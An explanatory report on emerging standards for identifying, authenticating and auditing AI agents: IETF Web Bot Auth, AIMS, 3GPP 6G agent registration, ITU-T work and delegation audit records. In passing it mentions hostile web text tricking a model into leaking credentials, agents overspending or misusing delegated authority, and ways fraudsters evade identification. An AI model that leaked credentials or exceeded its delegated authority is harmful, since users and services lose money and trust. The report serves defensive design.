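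The charter limits the group to websites meant mainly for people. It covers search crawlers, archivers, collectors of AI training data and agents acting for users, but not interfaces built for software, such as those agents use to call each other. The group may not authenticate the user behind an agent, track bots' reputations, or develop techniques for telling bots that don't take part from human visitors. The last restriction matters a great deal for whether signing can become hard to avoid.

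### The dispute over use cases

The group met in Montreal twelve days after it was approved and found that many people in the room disagreed with its charter. According to the minutes (IETF, 2025), Eric Rescorla, Martin Thomson and Brian Campbell asked what problem the documents were meant to solve. The chairs dropped the detailed presentations and returned to discussing the purpose of the work.

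Thomson described that purpose as reputation, which would let sites offer better service to bots they trusted. Rescorla replied that the Internet is for users and that he didn't care what happened to the bots. He wanted to preserve anonymous browsing, and proposed that the group look for ways to protect sites from heavy traffic without singling out particular bots. Alissa Cooper doubted that sites needed identity at all, arguing that they care about behaviour and that identity is a poor proxy for it.

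Daniel Gillmor gave the example that had the most effect. In it, *Consumer Reports*, an American magazine that tests products, sends a bot to check what prices a shop shows to anonymous customers. If the bot has to identify itself, the shop can show it different prices and the test is worthless. Samuel Schlesinger found this very compelling and said letting a site block such a bot would be a bad outcome. Gillmor also feared that signing would mainly create a fast lane for well-resourced companies, which is part of the wider worry about capture. David Schinazi, one of the chairs, conceded that they had perhaps "jumped the gun" and should have held another BoF.

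The group spent much of the following months on the question it had skipped. The agenda for an online meeting in April (IETF, 2026) allotted 30 minutes to a list of use cases by Mark Nottingham and 20 minutes to the use cases of companies that collect data from websites. The July agenda (IETF, 2026) allotted 40 minutes each to the signature protocol and a rival approach. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (IETF, 2026) describes the rival approach, which would let a bot show that it deserves access without revealing which bot it is.

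The adopted draft addresses some of the criticism. It adds a table of use cases and a section stating that a missing signature is not evidence of anything, since the sender might be a person, an honest bot or a dishonest one. But Gillmor's objection still stands, because the use cases include "providing different content to bots", which would ruin the price check. The bot's only protection is its freedom not to sign, and any pressure to sign would take that away.

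### AIMS: treating the agent as a workload

Web Bot Auth suits a visit to an unfamiliar website. Much of what companies want agents to do happens inside accounts and business systems, where the service also has to know whom the agent is acting for and what it may do. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) addresses that situation. Its six authors work for companies including Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Okta, which sells identity software. They posted it as draft-klrc-aiagent-auth. WIMSE, the working group on identities for programs, has since adopted it, and the original draft's status page shows that draft-ietf-wimse-aims replaced it in September 2026.

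AIMS, the Agent Identity Management System, is a model of how to combine existing standards and defines no new protocol. According to Lombardo in *Assembly Required*, the authors took this approach because they kept seeing proposals for agent identity that reinvented what engineers had already built for other software. They concluded that the field had "an assembly gap" rather than a shortage of standards.

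Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as a workload, the industry's word for a program running in a computing environment. Each agent gets one identifier, unique within a "trust domain", the set of systems under one administrator. It also gets a credential that ties the identifier to a cryptographic key. Before issuing the credential, the administrator's system can check where the agent is running and whether anyone has altered its software. The credential expires soon and the system renews it automatically, so a stolen one quickly becomes useless. Kasselman and colleagues reject the common practice of giving an agent a fixed API key, a long password that works for whoever holds it. They also forbid giving the AI model any access to the credentials, because hostile text on a web page could cause the model to reveal them.

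OAuth handles the traveller's permission. Suppose she has an account with a hotel chain and wants her agent to use it:

1. The agent sends her to the chain's login page, where she signs in herself and approves the access it has requested.
2. The chain's authorisation server, the system that grants access, gives the agent a one-time code.
3. The agent returns the code and authenticates itself with its own short-lived credential.
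4. The server issues an access token, which contains one identifier for the agent and another for the traveller.
5. The agent presents the token with its booking, and the hotel's system uses both identifiers to decide whether to allow it.

The agent never learns her password, and the chain can withdraw the agent's access without locking her out. If the agent later attempts something riskier, the server can ask her to approve it on her phone. A click on "approve" in the agent's window is not enough, because the hotel would have only the agent's report that she clicked. Lombardo admits that the existing protocol for such requests is poorly suited to approvals that become necessary halfway through a task, and points to a new draft meant to fix this.

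Lombardo also argues that commercial use is already validating the model, because OpenAI, Anthropic and the data company Snowflake let customers' programs log in with short-lived credentials instead of API keys. These deployments show that the credentials work at scale, but they involve programs connecting to those three companies' platforms. They are little evidence of whether a hotel would accept a credential from an agent it has never dealt with. The underlying standards are also unfinished. API Evangelist, a website about software interfaces, noted in 2026 that WIMSE's architecture document had been through eight revisions since April 2024 and that none of the group's work had yet become an RFC.

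AIMS and Web Bot Auth aren't fully compatible either. WIMSE uses HTTP Message Signatures in its own way, and when asked in July whether it was aligned with Web Bot Auth, its editor Yaron Sheffer said no. An agent that reads a hotel's web pages and then books through the hotel's API might have to sign its requests in two ways.

### Is an agent just a workload?

Pieter Kasselman argued for the draft at an online meeting in June. He said that the IETF isn't starting from scratch because AI is software, and that people tend to invent new "AI" protocols because they mistakenly believe everything about agents is new. Most speakers supported the work, including Sheffer, although he thought the draft read like a "shopping list of standards" and didn't make clear how WIMSE and OAuth would divide the job. Justin Richer, a chair of the group speaking for himself, asked what it means for an agent to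 look like a workload, according to the minutes in IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026).

The answer did not satisfy everyone in Vienna the following month. One participant opposed adopting the draft for the time being because it conflated definitions, and another asked whether it could separate agents from workloads. A third didn't believe all agents are workloads, and asked whether something with only a client identifier and a password would count as one.

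This disagreement is partly about terminology, but it also involves two practical problems. The first is that, unlike a workload, the traveller's own handset has no administrator. A company can run a trust domain for the agents in its own data centre, and could extend it to its employees' phones with the software that already manages those phones. The provider of the traveller's agent might do this for her handset, but it has much less control over a private phone than over its own servers.

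The other problem is that a service can predict less from an agent's identifier than from that of other software. When a payroll program authenticates itself, the service knows roughly what it will do, because its code is fixed. Lombardo himself notes that an agent decides which tools to call while it is running, through reasoning that did not exist when it was deployed. Two copies of the same agent can behave quite differently after reading different web pages. Services therefore have to rely more on limits on what the agent may do. AIMS can accommodate such limits through OAuth, so this is more an objection to relying on the identifier alone than to AIMS itself.

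Some later proposals distinguish one instance from another. For example, *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) adapts AIMS to platforms that host many agents for each customer. The platform gives each agent its own identifier, never assigns that identifier to another agent, and vouches for it with a signature. Carleton works for Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to implement such a scheme, but the proposal is still an individual draft.

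### When signing is hard to refuse

Both approaches depend on the agent's cooperation. Meunier and Major state that a client may choose whether to sign, and that an agent that doesn't want to identify itself should not use their protocol. A fraudster can leave out the three header fields and send the same booking, which will look like any other browser request. This seriously limits identification as a way to control harmful agents, because the agents that cause deliberate harm have the most reason to stay unsigned.

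The usual reply is that websites can make signing worthwhile by slowing down unsigned agents, refusing them certain pages or turning them away. CHEQ, a security company, reports that signed agents already qualify for higher rate limits and certain actions on Shopify, which runs online shops for many retailers. The protocol also lets a website refuse an unsigned request and demand a signature. If enough popular sites did this, signing would be required in practice, though still formally voluntary.

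How much a site can pressure agents to sign their requests depends on whether it can recognise those that don't. It can easily reward agents that sign, since it only has to check the signatures it receives. Penalising unsigned agents is much harder, because ordinary browsers don't sign their requests either, and a rule against all unsigned requests would shut out nearly all human visitors. The site has to guess which unsigned visitors are software, and the charter prevents the working group from helping with that. If a hotel site has 1,000 human visitors and 50 unsigned agents in a day, it would obstruct 70 people even at 7%, the lowest error rate in the University of Bamberg study, which is more than the number of agents it could catch.

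Agents in data centres therefore face more pressure to sign their requests. Their traffic is easy to suspect of being automated, so a site can demand a signature with little risk of turning away human visitors. Large providers have good reason to comply, because they want their agents to get through and have reputations to protect. However, as long as Google signs only some of its requests, a site that rejects every unsigned request from a Google address will reject genuine ones.

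Pressure to sign also makes a signature less useful for telling honest agents from fraudulent ones. When signing brings few advantages, the agents that sign are mostly those whose providers want to be recognised. Once sites block unsigned agents, fraudsters will register domains, publish keys and sign too. Sites will then have to judge each domain by its record, and an honest newcomer will have no better record than a new fraudster. John Levine told the Montreal meeting that the problem felt very similar to spam, and that email reputation still isn't perfect after three decades.

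Agents that run on the user's own device are under the least pressure to sign their requests, because those requests come from the same addresses as human customers' requests. They are also the hardest to equip with keys. If the provider put one private key on millions of phones, someone would soon extract it. A separate key for each phone would let websites track its owner from site to site. The provider could keep the key and sign each request remotely, but it would then learn every site the agent visits, including any that might otherwise have stayed private on the phone. When a traveller's agent books from her phone, her mobile operator has already verified a key on the device, the one in her SIM.

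## Agent identification through the mobile operator

For decades, mobile operators have put a unique secret key on every SIM and checked it before letting the phone onto the network. Agent providers would struggle to give every phone such a key themselves. 3GPP is now studying whether 6G networks should extend the operator's check from the phone to the AI agents running on it.

### How a phone joins the network

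A phone has two lasting identifiers. The subscriber identifier is stored in the SIM and identifies the account. The equipment identifier, or IMEI, identifies the handset. If a user moves the SIM to a new phone, the subscriber identifier stays the same but the equipment identifier changes. The SIM can prove that the subscriber identifier is genuine, but the phone reports its equipment identifier without proof, and tampering can make it report a false one.

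A 5G phone joins the network in four steps:

1. The phone asks to register. It sends a temporary identity if it has one, and otherwise its permanent identity, encrypted if the operator has enabled that.
2. The network sends the SIM a random number. The SIM combines the number with its secret key to compute a response, and the network compares this with the response that the home operator computed from its own copy of the key. The SIM also checks that the challenge is genuine. The key never leaves the SIM.
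3. The network looks up what the subscription allows, such as roaming, and may check the equipment identifier against a list of stolen phones.
4. The phone asks for a data connection. The network assigns it an IP address and applies the operator's policy, which can set the maximum speed, the priority of the traffic and what it costs.

The phone and the core network do this by signalling, which means exchanging control messages separate from app data. Once the connection is up, any app on the phone can use it without a further check.

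The operator has authenticated a subscription. It doesn't know whether the traveller or her daughter is holding the phone, or which app sent a particular packet. 3GPP has worked on the first problem before. According to material from CAMARA, a project that develops programming interfaces for operators, an earlier 5G study listed identifying the human user of a subscription as a key issue.

The 5G standards mostly do not govern AI applications. 3GPP's *23.501v20.2.0*, the main architecture specification for 5G, places an application's AI decisions and internal logic outside 3GPP's scope. An operator can charge separately for AI traffic only if the application's server supplies the information needed to distinguish that traffic.

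### Agents in the 6G requirements

3GPP studied what 6G should do from late 2024 to early 2026, and its report, TR 22.870, discusses agents at length. 3GPP's *Pseudo-CR on End Of Drafting AI tables for approval* (2026), a February draft of the report's AI requirements, defines an AI agent as an "automated intelligent entity" that pursues a particular goal for someone or something else, whether or not it acts autonomously. This broad definition doesn't mention an AI model, and it covers machines as well as apps. *6G progress on Multi-Agent collaboration*, by Liang of the network equipment maker ZTE and Yu of the operator China Telecom, gives examples including cars that infer what the driver wants and robots that inspect dangerous sites.

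By one count, the 3GPP study contains 62 AI use cases, of which more than 25 involve agents. In over 80% of these, agents have to communicate across a boundary, for example between a phone and the operator's network or between the network and another company's server. The cases range from housekeeping and a child's health assistant to planning a disaster rescue. At one meeting, companies proposed 16 new agent use cases and 3GPP agreed to four, according to a China Telecom draft posted to the IETF.

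The February draft then turns the use cases into requirements. Subject to the operator's policy, regulation and the subscriber's permission, a 6G network would:

- let an authorised agent register information about itself, such as its capabilities and who may use it;
- link the agent to a subscriber, permanently or temporarily;
- authenticate and authorise the agent when it asks for a network service;
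- help registered agents find each other and communicate.

An agent could also send the network an "intent", which states a goal but not how to reach it. The traveller's agent might ask for a video call that doesn't drop during a train journey, and an AI agent inside the network could work out which settings to change.

None of this is binding yet. An early version of 3GPP's *Study on 6G Use Cases and Service Requirements* (2025) carried a notice that it "shall not be implemented", and the February draft calls its requirements "potential". 3GPP will put the binding requirements in a separate specification, TS 22.270, which it was still drafting in July 2026. Liang and Yu summarise the requirements in six points, including that the network shall support the management, registration and discovery of agents on subscribers' devices.

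The work is mostly meant to provide services. All the requirements for third-party agents in the February draft concern agents that request something from the network, and none requires the network to detect agents that haven't registered. The architecture work has a similar aim. An early 3GPP text on using AI in the 6G core network lists its goals as customised services, better performance and compatibility between different makers' equipment.

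### Registering an agent on a phone

3GPP's architecture group has divided its 6G study into "key issues". Key issue 18 is about how the core network itself should use AI, while key issue 19 covers what the network should do for agents on phones and on other companies' servers.

For agents on phones, companies sent 21 papers to the group's meeting in Goa in February 2026. 3GPP's *KI#19* (2026), a summary that China Mobile, Apple and Samsung edited, sorts them into two designs. Twenty papers contributed to a design in which the core network identifies agents, authorises them and helps them find each other. Only two contributed to the alternative, which leaves these jobs to servers that the operator runs outside the core. (One paper covers both.)

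Suppose the traveller's agent needs to agree dates with her sister's agent, which runs on another phone. Under the first design, the main options fit together roughly like this:

1. The traveller's phone registers and authenticates with its SIM as before.
2. Her agent asks the core network for an identifier through a signalling message, or the agent provider's server asks on its behalf.
3. The agent registers by sending the network its identifier and a description of its skills, and the network decides whether to accept it.
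4. The agent asks the network to find the sister's agent, either by its identifier or by what it can do.
5. The two agents exchange data, in most proposals over the kind of connection that apps already use.

Step 2 is optional because some proposals omit it. Step 3 has wider support, with 12 papers in favour of registering agents through signalling.

An earlier version of 3GPP's *KI#19* (2026) names the companies behind each option, and on identifiers they were far apart:

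- Huawei and CATT, a Chinese equipment developer, would have the network issue an identifier on request and tie it to the phone's own.
- ZTE would issue a digital identity, with credentials, when the phone first registers.
- OPPO and LG would give each agent two identifiers, one internal and one external.
- InterDigital, a wireless research company, would also allow an agent to assign itself an identifier when it starts.
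- China Mobile noted that an agent might have its own SIM, in which case it would only need to register its attributes.

These options differ greatly in how the identifier could be used. An agent that can name itself can presumably return under a new name after being blocked. A SIM of its own would give the agent a well-protected key, but that suits a delivery robot better than an agent that is one of a dozen apps on a phone. Two identifiers could help with privacy if other agents saw only the external one.

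By July the discussion had moved towards a permanent identifier. *Multiple Agents Collaboration in 6G Network* (Shuang and Menghan, 2026), an Internet-Draft by the same two engineers who wrote the slides, describes this as an assumption of the study. The identifier could be preconfigured in the agent or assigned by the network. According to the slides, it stays valid for the agent's whole life, but it is unclear whether reinstalling the app would produce a new one. Two candidate formats are a network access identifier, which looks like an email address (`agent27@operator.example`), and a decentralised identifier, which doesn't depend on a central registry.

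The operator can be confident that the agent is on the traveller's phone, because the request arrives over a connection that her SIM has authenticated. But the SIM doesn't authenticate the software, so any app could ask for an identifier under the name of a well-known product. In one option, the network assigns the identifier only after authentication with an external server, which the agent's provider could run. The operator would then rely on the provider to vouch for its agent, much as a hotel does under Web Bot Auth.

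A permanent agent identifier also carries a privacy risk, which 3GPP knows well from its work on concealing subscribers' permanent identifiers. The earlier version of the summary leaves security questions to be coordinated with 3GPP's security group. Operators would hold the identifier in the same core network where they carry out interception orders, so how long they keep it and who may request it will matter as much as how well they encrypt it.

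What Liang and Yu call an agent gateway could control access. It would allocate identifiers, keep the register of authorised agents and tools, and check each agent against the operator's policy and the subscription. It would also translate agents' requests into commands that the rest of the network can process. The gateway may consist of several functions in different parts of the network. Qualcomm has proposed a similar "AI Agent Proxy" to authenticate agents on phones and elsewhere.

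The table shows how settled the main points were in the documents of February to July 2026.

| Status | Points |
|---|---|
| Settled in the requirements study, though not yet binding | The general definition of an AI agent; support for registering, authenticating and discovering agents |
| Working assumption | A permanent identifier for an agent on a phone |
| Proposals from individual companies | A SIM for the agent (China Mobile); identity issued when the phone first registers (ZTE); a proxy that authenticates agents (Qualcomm); authorisation by the agents themselves (Boost Mobile) |
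| Undecided | Who allocates the identifier and in what format; what counts as an agent on a phone; roaming; what happens when a phone falls back to 5G; whether the gateway is one function or several |

Some of the undecided points are fundamental. 3GPP has a general definition of an AI agent, but the February summary leaves the definition of an agent on a phone "for further study", meaning that the group has put it off. Roaming is also left for further study, so it isn't clear whether the traveller's agent would still be registered when she lands in Lisbon. Qualcomm's proposal would route her agent's traffic through her home network. Fallback matters because 6G networks will take years to reach full coverage, and early 6G phones will often drop to 5G.

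In the less popular design, agents would register with the operator's servers over an ordinary data connection. This avoids the fallback problem because the connection works the same way on 5G. Another version of 3GPP's *KI#19* (2026) states that this design needs no enhancement of the 6G core. That would make it quicker to deploy, but would also give the operator's server little advantage over anyone else's.

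### Decisions due in 2027

Key issue 18 is at least as contested. A 3GPP summary for the Goa meeting merged 47 contributions on it. By May the group had advanced two competing approaches, according to ABI Research's *3GPP Formalizes Two Competing Architectural Directions for AI in the 6G Core*. One would add agents to the core network as new functions that use the existing ones as tools. The other, as Shuang and Menghan describe it, would put AI in a separate domain above the traditional core, with its own entry point for phones and outside companies. The choice between them will affect key issue 19, because it determines where an agent's request enters the network and which part checks it.

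Both architectures depend on protocols that 3GPP would prefer not to write itself. Shuang and Menghan explain that 6G networks have to be stable and compatible, so 3GPP won't directly consider existing open-source agent protocols as candidates and prefers to reuse IETF protocols. Liang and Yu give two dates:

- In the first quarter of 2027, 3GPP is to conclude whether to refer to IETF agent protocols at all.
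- By the third quarter of 2027, it is to settle how to refer to them or enhance them.

Their timeline also calls for stable working-group drafts of the candidate protocols, which is a demanding schedule for the IETF. *Agent protocols for 6G*, an IETF Internet-Draft from October 2025, had already warned that the IETF would need to finish in time for 3GPP's "challenging workplan". DAWN, the IETF group on discovering agents, received its charter on 22 October 2026, and 3GPP is due to make its first decision in the first quarter of 2027. The two bodies also want different things from discovery. 3GPP's proposals let an agent search for another by its skills, while DAWN's charter rules out work on catalogues of agents' capabilities during its first phase.

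Shuang and Menghan mention that if the IETF isn't ready, 3GPP could define its own protocols for traffic between phones and the operator's network, and for traffic inside that network. By July, 3GPP's study of AI protocols had recorded only two design considerations and no candidate protocols. The first 6G specifications are due in March 2029 at the earliest, so no operator is likely to offer standardised agent registration before then.

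### The ITU-T's programme

The ITU-T has started more projects on agents than 3GPP has key issues, but the ITU-T projects are at an earlier stage. Most belong to Study Group 17, which is responsible for security. ITU-T's *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026), a letter to the IETF that also asks for cooperation, reports 25 agent-related work items in June 2026. Eight predate the group's plenary in Geneva that month, and the group created the other 17 there.

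The plenary approved no text on agents. It determined one of the 25 items, a general document on security requirements for AI systems, so member states can now be asked to approve it under the traditional process. Ten of the others are planned as technical reports rather than Recommendations. Many items deal with attacks on agents or their safe use in a particular setting, such as public health services. One is a report on vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent framework.

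Six items are mainly about identity, and three of those come closest to the question of an agent identifier:

| Work item | Planned content |
|---|---|
| X.dpidm-aAI | Terminology and design guidelines for managing agents' identities |
| X.aiidm | A common data model for an agent's identity, including links to its controller, its AI model and the policies that apply to it |
| XSTR.athena | A technical report on "telco-grade" identity for agents, covering identification, delegation, lifecycle and accountability across networks |

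X.aiidm addresses the problem that a single identifier can't represent the model, the provider and the principal at once. A common record that listed them separately would be useful to any of the schemes under discussion, including those of the IETF and 3GPP. XSTR.athena is closest to 3GPP's work because it starts from the view that existing identity systems, designed for people, devices and applications, are insufficient for autonomous agents. The IETF's AIMS draft takes almost the opposite view.

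People within the ITU-T also disagree about this. *Defining the layered identity management model for agentic AI* (Comparin, 2026), a slide presentation from March, calls the question of whether an agent is a workload a "hot debate". Debora Comparin works for Thales, a large maker of SIMs, and chairs one of the study group's working parties. Her slides separate four layers of agent identity: the client in a particular protocol, the lasting software entity, the network address of a service, and the running workload. The technologies she lists for these layers include OAuth, the domain name system and WIMSE. She does not include a mobile subscription among the layers, and she writes "Accountability?" beside them.

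Comparin now co-chairs the Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI (FG-TIDA), which the ITU launched in Geneva on 9 July 2026. In its launch statement, the ITU (2026) promised frameworks that preserve meaningful human control over agents, and ways to keep their behaviour trustworthy and accountable throughout their lifecycle. The ITU's terms of reference for the group are narrower. They cover identity, delegation, agent discovery, and how a system might grant trust to an agent and later revoke it, but exclude agent protocols, AI governance and the content of national digital identities. FG-TIDA could therefore describe how to withdraw trust from a misbehaving agent, but it isn't meant to decide when anyone should do so.

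The Secure Identity Alliance, an industry association that supports the group, reports that 42 member states and 47 companies back it. Secure Identity Alliance's *SAVE THE DATE! Paris Week 2026* (2026) announced the first meeting for 30 November and 1 December at UNESCO in Paris, hosted by the French interior ministry. As of 5 December, no results appear to be public. A kick-off meeting is more likely to produce a work plan than a technical text. A second meeting is due in Geneva in January 2027. The group's texts will go to Study Group 17 as preparatory material.

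### What an operator's identifier could govern

The operator would have the most control over agents in its own network. Shuang and Menghan describe a governance function in one of the two architectures that would audit agents' plans and translate their decisions into fixed, standardised requests. This would be a safeguard against an agent misconfiguring a network that serves millions of people. The agent couldn't easily avoid it, because the operator runs both the agent and the governance function.

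An agent identifier is more useful on a phone that runs several agents than on a robot or car with its own SIM. The operator can already cut the whole robot or car off from the mobile network by suspending its subscription. If one agent on a phone floods the network with requests, the operator could withdraw that agent's registration and leave the user's calls, maps and other agents working. The operator could also record which agent asked for a service and which subscriber it was linked to.

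All this applies only to agents that register, and an agent can easily work without registering. In the hotel booking example, the traveller's agent opens a browser on her phone and sends an encrypted request over the data connection that her SIM has already authenticated. It doesn't need the network to find another agent or interpret an intent. The operator carries the packets as it would for any app, and sees no agent identifier because the agent never requested one.

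An operator could try to make registration compulsory, but it would need a way to recognise unregistered agents, and encryption hides most of the signs that would identify them. The phone's operating system is better placed to recognise them because it can identify which app opened each connection. 5G operators can already send phones rules that direct a particular app's traffic onto a particular connection, and the phones apply those rules. A similar rule for agents would depend on Apple and Google, whose operating systems run on nearly all phones. It would also be hard to apply to a browser that the traveller and her agent use at different times.

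A mobile operator is even less able to identify an agent in a cloud data centre, because the agent's booking request never crosses a mobile core network. Under 3GPP's plans, agents on outside servers could contact the operator through a protocol such as MCP or A2A, but would have to authenticate themselves first. They would contact the operator to obtain a service it sells, such as a better connection for a customer's video call. A cloud agent that books a hotel room or attacks the hotel's website has no reason to contact the operator.

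Even when an agent registers, the hotel doesn't automatically learn of it. The phone and the operator exchange the identifier, and nothing in the current proposals adds it to an ordinary web request. The operator could offer to confirm an agent's registration, as some operators already confirm to banks that a connection belongs to a given phone number. But the hotel would then need an arrangement covering all its guests' operators, whereas it can check a signature on the request by fetching a small file from the agent provider's website.

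## Traffic attribution: from a connection to a responsible party

A hotel can check the signature on a booking to learn whose agent sent it, but the signature doesn't identify who caused a mistake. If the booking is for a non-refundable room in the wrong week, the signature would be valid whether the traveller typed the wrong dates, her agent misread them, a subagent from another company changed them, or the hotel's own page caused the software to select the wrong ones.

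Attribution, the search for the responsible party, usually starts with a complaint. A service may know exactly which software called it but not who is responsible for the result. Conversely, an operator can trace an unsigned request to a subscriber without knowing that an agent was involved.

Flanagan considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents. Her examples are an agent that overspends on a trip, one that buys something its user told it not to, and one that leaks confidential information during a legitimate task. To settle any of these cases, someone has to find out what authority each participant had and how they used it.

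### What a network's own records can prove

A web server normally records the time of each request and the address it came from. If the traveller's agent works through her phone, the trail from there has three steps:

1. The hotel looks up the address in a public registry and finds the operator that holds it.
2. The operator checks its translation log. It tells apart subscribers who share an address by port, a number between 0 and 65,535. The log links an address, a port and a time to one subscriber.
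3. The operator looks up the account.

The second step often fails because common web-server log formats leave out the port. If an operator reserves 1,000 ports for each subscriber, about 64 subscribers can use one address at the same time, and a hotel that logged only the address can't tell which of them connected. Operators also reassign ports, so an inaccurate clock can lead to the wrong subscriber. Operators delete their own logs after a while, and a hotel usually can't see them without help from the police or a court.

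Even with a perfect log, the operator can trace a connection only to the subscription. The traveller and her agent use the same browser over the same connection, so the operator has no record of which of them pressed "book".

For an agent in a data centre, the registry leads to a cloud company, the cloud company's records lead to the agent provider, and the provider's records lead to a user's account. That trail can be more precise, but it depends on three companies keeping records and agreeing to share them. A fraudster can avoid being identified by renting a server with a stolen card. He can also relay his traffic through an uninvolved person's home connection, so that the logs lead to that person instead.

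### Recognising agents by their traffic alone

An operator might try to fill this gap by inferring from the traffic which connections belong to agents. Researchers have known for about two decades that the size and timing of encrypted packets can reveal which website someone is visiting. An agent might also leave a recognisable timing pattern if it loads a page, pauses while a model decides what to do, and then clicks.

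However, agents change faster than anyone can collect examples of them. A classifier trained on agent traffic from June 2026 would have had no examples of Muse, the busiest agent by October. Also, agents that drive an ordinary browser produce that browser's packets. The error rates in the University of Bamberg study, 7% at best, are for detection systems in general, so they don't measure this task directly. But the task is probably harder for an operator than for a website, because encryption hides clicks and form entries from the operator.

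Even a much better detector would run into trouble, because most users are human. Suppose an operator examines a million browsing sessions, and its detector catches 95% of the agents. The share of its flags that are correct is

correct flags = (a × 0.95) / (a × 0.95 + (1 − a) × f)

where *a* is the proportion of sessions that belong to agents and *f* is the false-positive rate, the proportion of human sessions that the detector flags by mistake.

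| False-positive rate | People wrongly flagged, if 1% of sessions are agents | Correct flags, if 1% are agents | Correct flags, if 10% are agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 69,300 | 12% | 60% |
| 1% | 9,900 | 49% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 990 | 91% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 99% | 99.9% |

The 1% column is probably more realistic for now, since DataDome's figure for all kinds of AI is 1.7%. At 1%, even if a detector wrongly flags only one person in a hundred, about half of its flags are wrong. That may be good enough for deciding whom to ask for an extra check, but it is far too unreliable for deciding whom to blame.

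Requiring two flags before acting would help only if the mistakes were independent. They probably aren't, because someone who navigates with a screen reader or fills in forms with a password manager is likely to look automated on every visit. Even a flawless detector would show only that software sent the request, not whose software it was or who told it to send the request.

### Records that follow the task

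*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) relies on records from the participants in a task instead of the network. Each participant records their own part and labels the record with a shared identifier, so an auditor can later put the parts together. The Internet-Draft is still an individual proposal by Mirja Kühlewind of Ericsson and Henk Birkholz of Fraunhofer SIT, a German research institute for IT security.

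They propose four types of record:

- An interaction record holds what passed between the user and the agent, such as a request, an approval or a refusal. It can also cover a conversation between two agents.
- A delegation record shows who gave authority to whom, for what, and with what limits.
- An action record describes something an agent did to an outside system, such as placing an order.
- An authorisation transition record notes a change in what an agent may do, for example because the user approved an extra step or a permission expired.

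Suppose the traveller asks her agent to buy a suitcase for under €150 that she can return. Her agent hands the purchase to a subagent run by another company. The subagent orders a €240 suitcase with no right of return. If every party kept records, they would hold the following:

| Step | Who holds the record | Type | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller instructs agent | The app she used | Interaction | A returnable suitcase for under €150 |
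| Agent instructs subagent | The agent provider | Delegation | Permission for one order, the price limit and an expiry time |
| Subagent places the order | The subagent's company | Action | The order as the subagent sent it |
| Shop accepts the order | The shop | Action, from the shop's side | The order as the shop received it: €240, no returns |

The shop's record might look like this. The format follows the examples in the draft, whose field names are placeholders, and the values are invented:

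```
{
  "event_id": "act-031",
  "trace_id": "trace-7f2",
  "parent_id": "del-012",
  "timestamp": "2026-12-05T10:04:00Z",
  "type": "action",
  "actor": { "type": "agent", "id": "buyer-9" },
  "on_behalf_of": { "type": "user", "id": "user-123" },
  "action": { "target": "shop.example",
              "operation": "create_order" },
  "delegation_chain": ["user-123", "agent-42", "buyer-9"]
}
```

All four records have the same `trace_id`. The `parent_id` identifies the event that led to this one, here the delegation to the subagent, so an auditor can work backwards from the order to the traveller's request. The `delegation_chain` lists everyone the authority passed through. Each participant may add names but not remove or reorder earlier ones.

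The auditor then looks for the point where the instruction changed. If the delegation record has a limit of €250, the traveller's agent made the mistake. If it has the correct limit, the subagent overspent. If the subagent also showed that limit to the shop, the shop should have refused the order. An authorisation transition record would show whether the traveller approved a higher price. If the subagent's record of the order differs from the shop's, at least one of the records is wrong.

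Identifying who made the error does not settle who pays, because the traveller's contract may make her agent provider responsible for any subagent it hires. But without the records, she would have to argue with three companies that could each blame the other two.

### Whether an auditor can believe the records

Because a company under investigation has an incentive to alter its records, Kühlewind and Birkholz treat the agent as untrusted and propose two optional safeguards.

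The first is attestation, a signed statement about a record and, in stronger forms, about the system that produced it. The weakest form is the agent's own signature. In the strongest, the system supplies evidence of what software it was running and how it was configured, and an independent verifier checks that evidence.

The second safeguard is a transparency log, a list where entries can be added but not removed unnoticed. The log's operator returns a receipt for each entry. Once the subagent's company registers its record of the suitcase order, it can't deny that the record existed or quietly replace it with a better one.

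Neither safeguard ensures that a record is true. Unmodified software can record the wrong price, and a company can get a receipt for a false statement. The best check is a second record from someone with different interests, which is why the shop's own account matters so much. The draft is slightly inconsistent about where action records come from. In one passage the agent produces them, and in another they come from the boundary where the action took effect. The second version is much more useful for attribution.

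The first link of the chain has a similar weakness. The traveller usually types her request into the agent provider's app, so one company would hold the records of both what she asked for and what its agent did. The draft allows one party to fill several roles but warns that this makes collusion easier. It suggests using an independent recorder or a transparency log. The log helps only if the provider registers her request before anyone knows there will be a dispute. Some agents might also keep their own audit stores and send each other copies, which is simpler but requires more trust in the companies that run them.

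Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that their design can't handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or collusion among all the parties. A larger problem for consumer agents is that they may not use the chain at all. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) distinguishes an agent that misuses the authority it received from one that acts through another route, such as its principal's own login. If the traveller's agent drives a browser in which she is already logged in, the hotel receives her session cookie. Its records will show that she made the booking, and the delegation record elsewhere will be irrelevant.

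Reece argues that when an agent acts with the principal's own credentials, no record can prove that the person who approved an action was distinct from the agent that carried it out. One solution is to run agents where they can't access those credentials. Another is for websites to refuse such credentials from agents, but a website would first have to recognise the agent. Sweeney (2026), an engineer commenting on the auditing proposal on an IETF mailing list, raised the same problem and asked how to maintain a delegation chain when one of its steps uses a cookie or an API key. This is common with agents that work through a browser.

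### AUDIT at the IETF

*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) is a May request to the IETF for a session that could lead to a working group. Kühlewind's co-proponents were Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft. Most of the proposal reuses existing work, including OAuth for permissions, WIMSE for identifiers and an IETF design for transparency logs. The only entirely new item was a data model for the records.

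The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July, so AUDIT had no session in Vienna. The rejection did not necessarily rule out a later session. According to the IETF's *BOF Requests*, the IETF had also declined a January request on secure collaboration between agents, then approved a revised version by June. By then it had also approved the sessions that became agentproto and DAWN, so three groups of agent proponents were already due to meet in July.

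AUDIT got its session at the November meeting in San Francisco. The IETF agenda set aside 90 minutes and ruled out presentations of particular solutions. Kühlewind was to explain the difference between logging and auditing. Three other speakers had five minutes each to present a use case: Jonathan Rosenberg on individual users, Warren Kumari on companies that set up cloud services, and Nick Steele on auditing speech and text. The largest block, 30 minutes, was for discussing the scope and charter, which had caused difficulty for agentproto.

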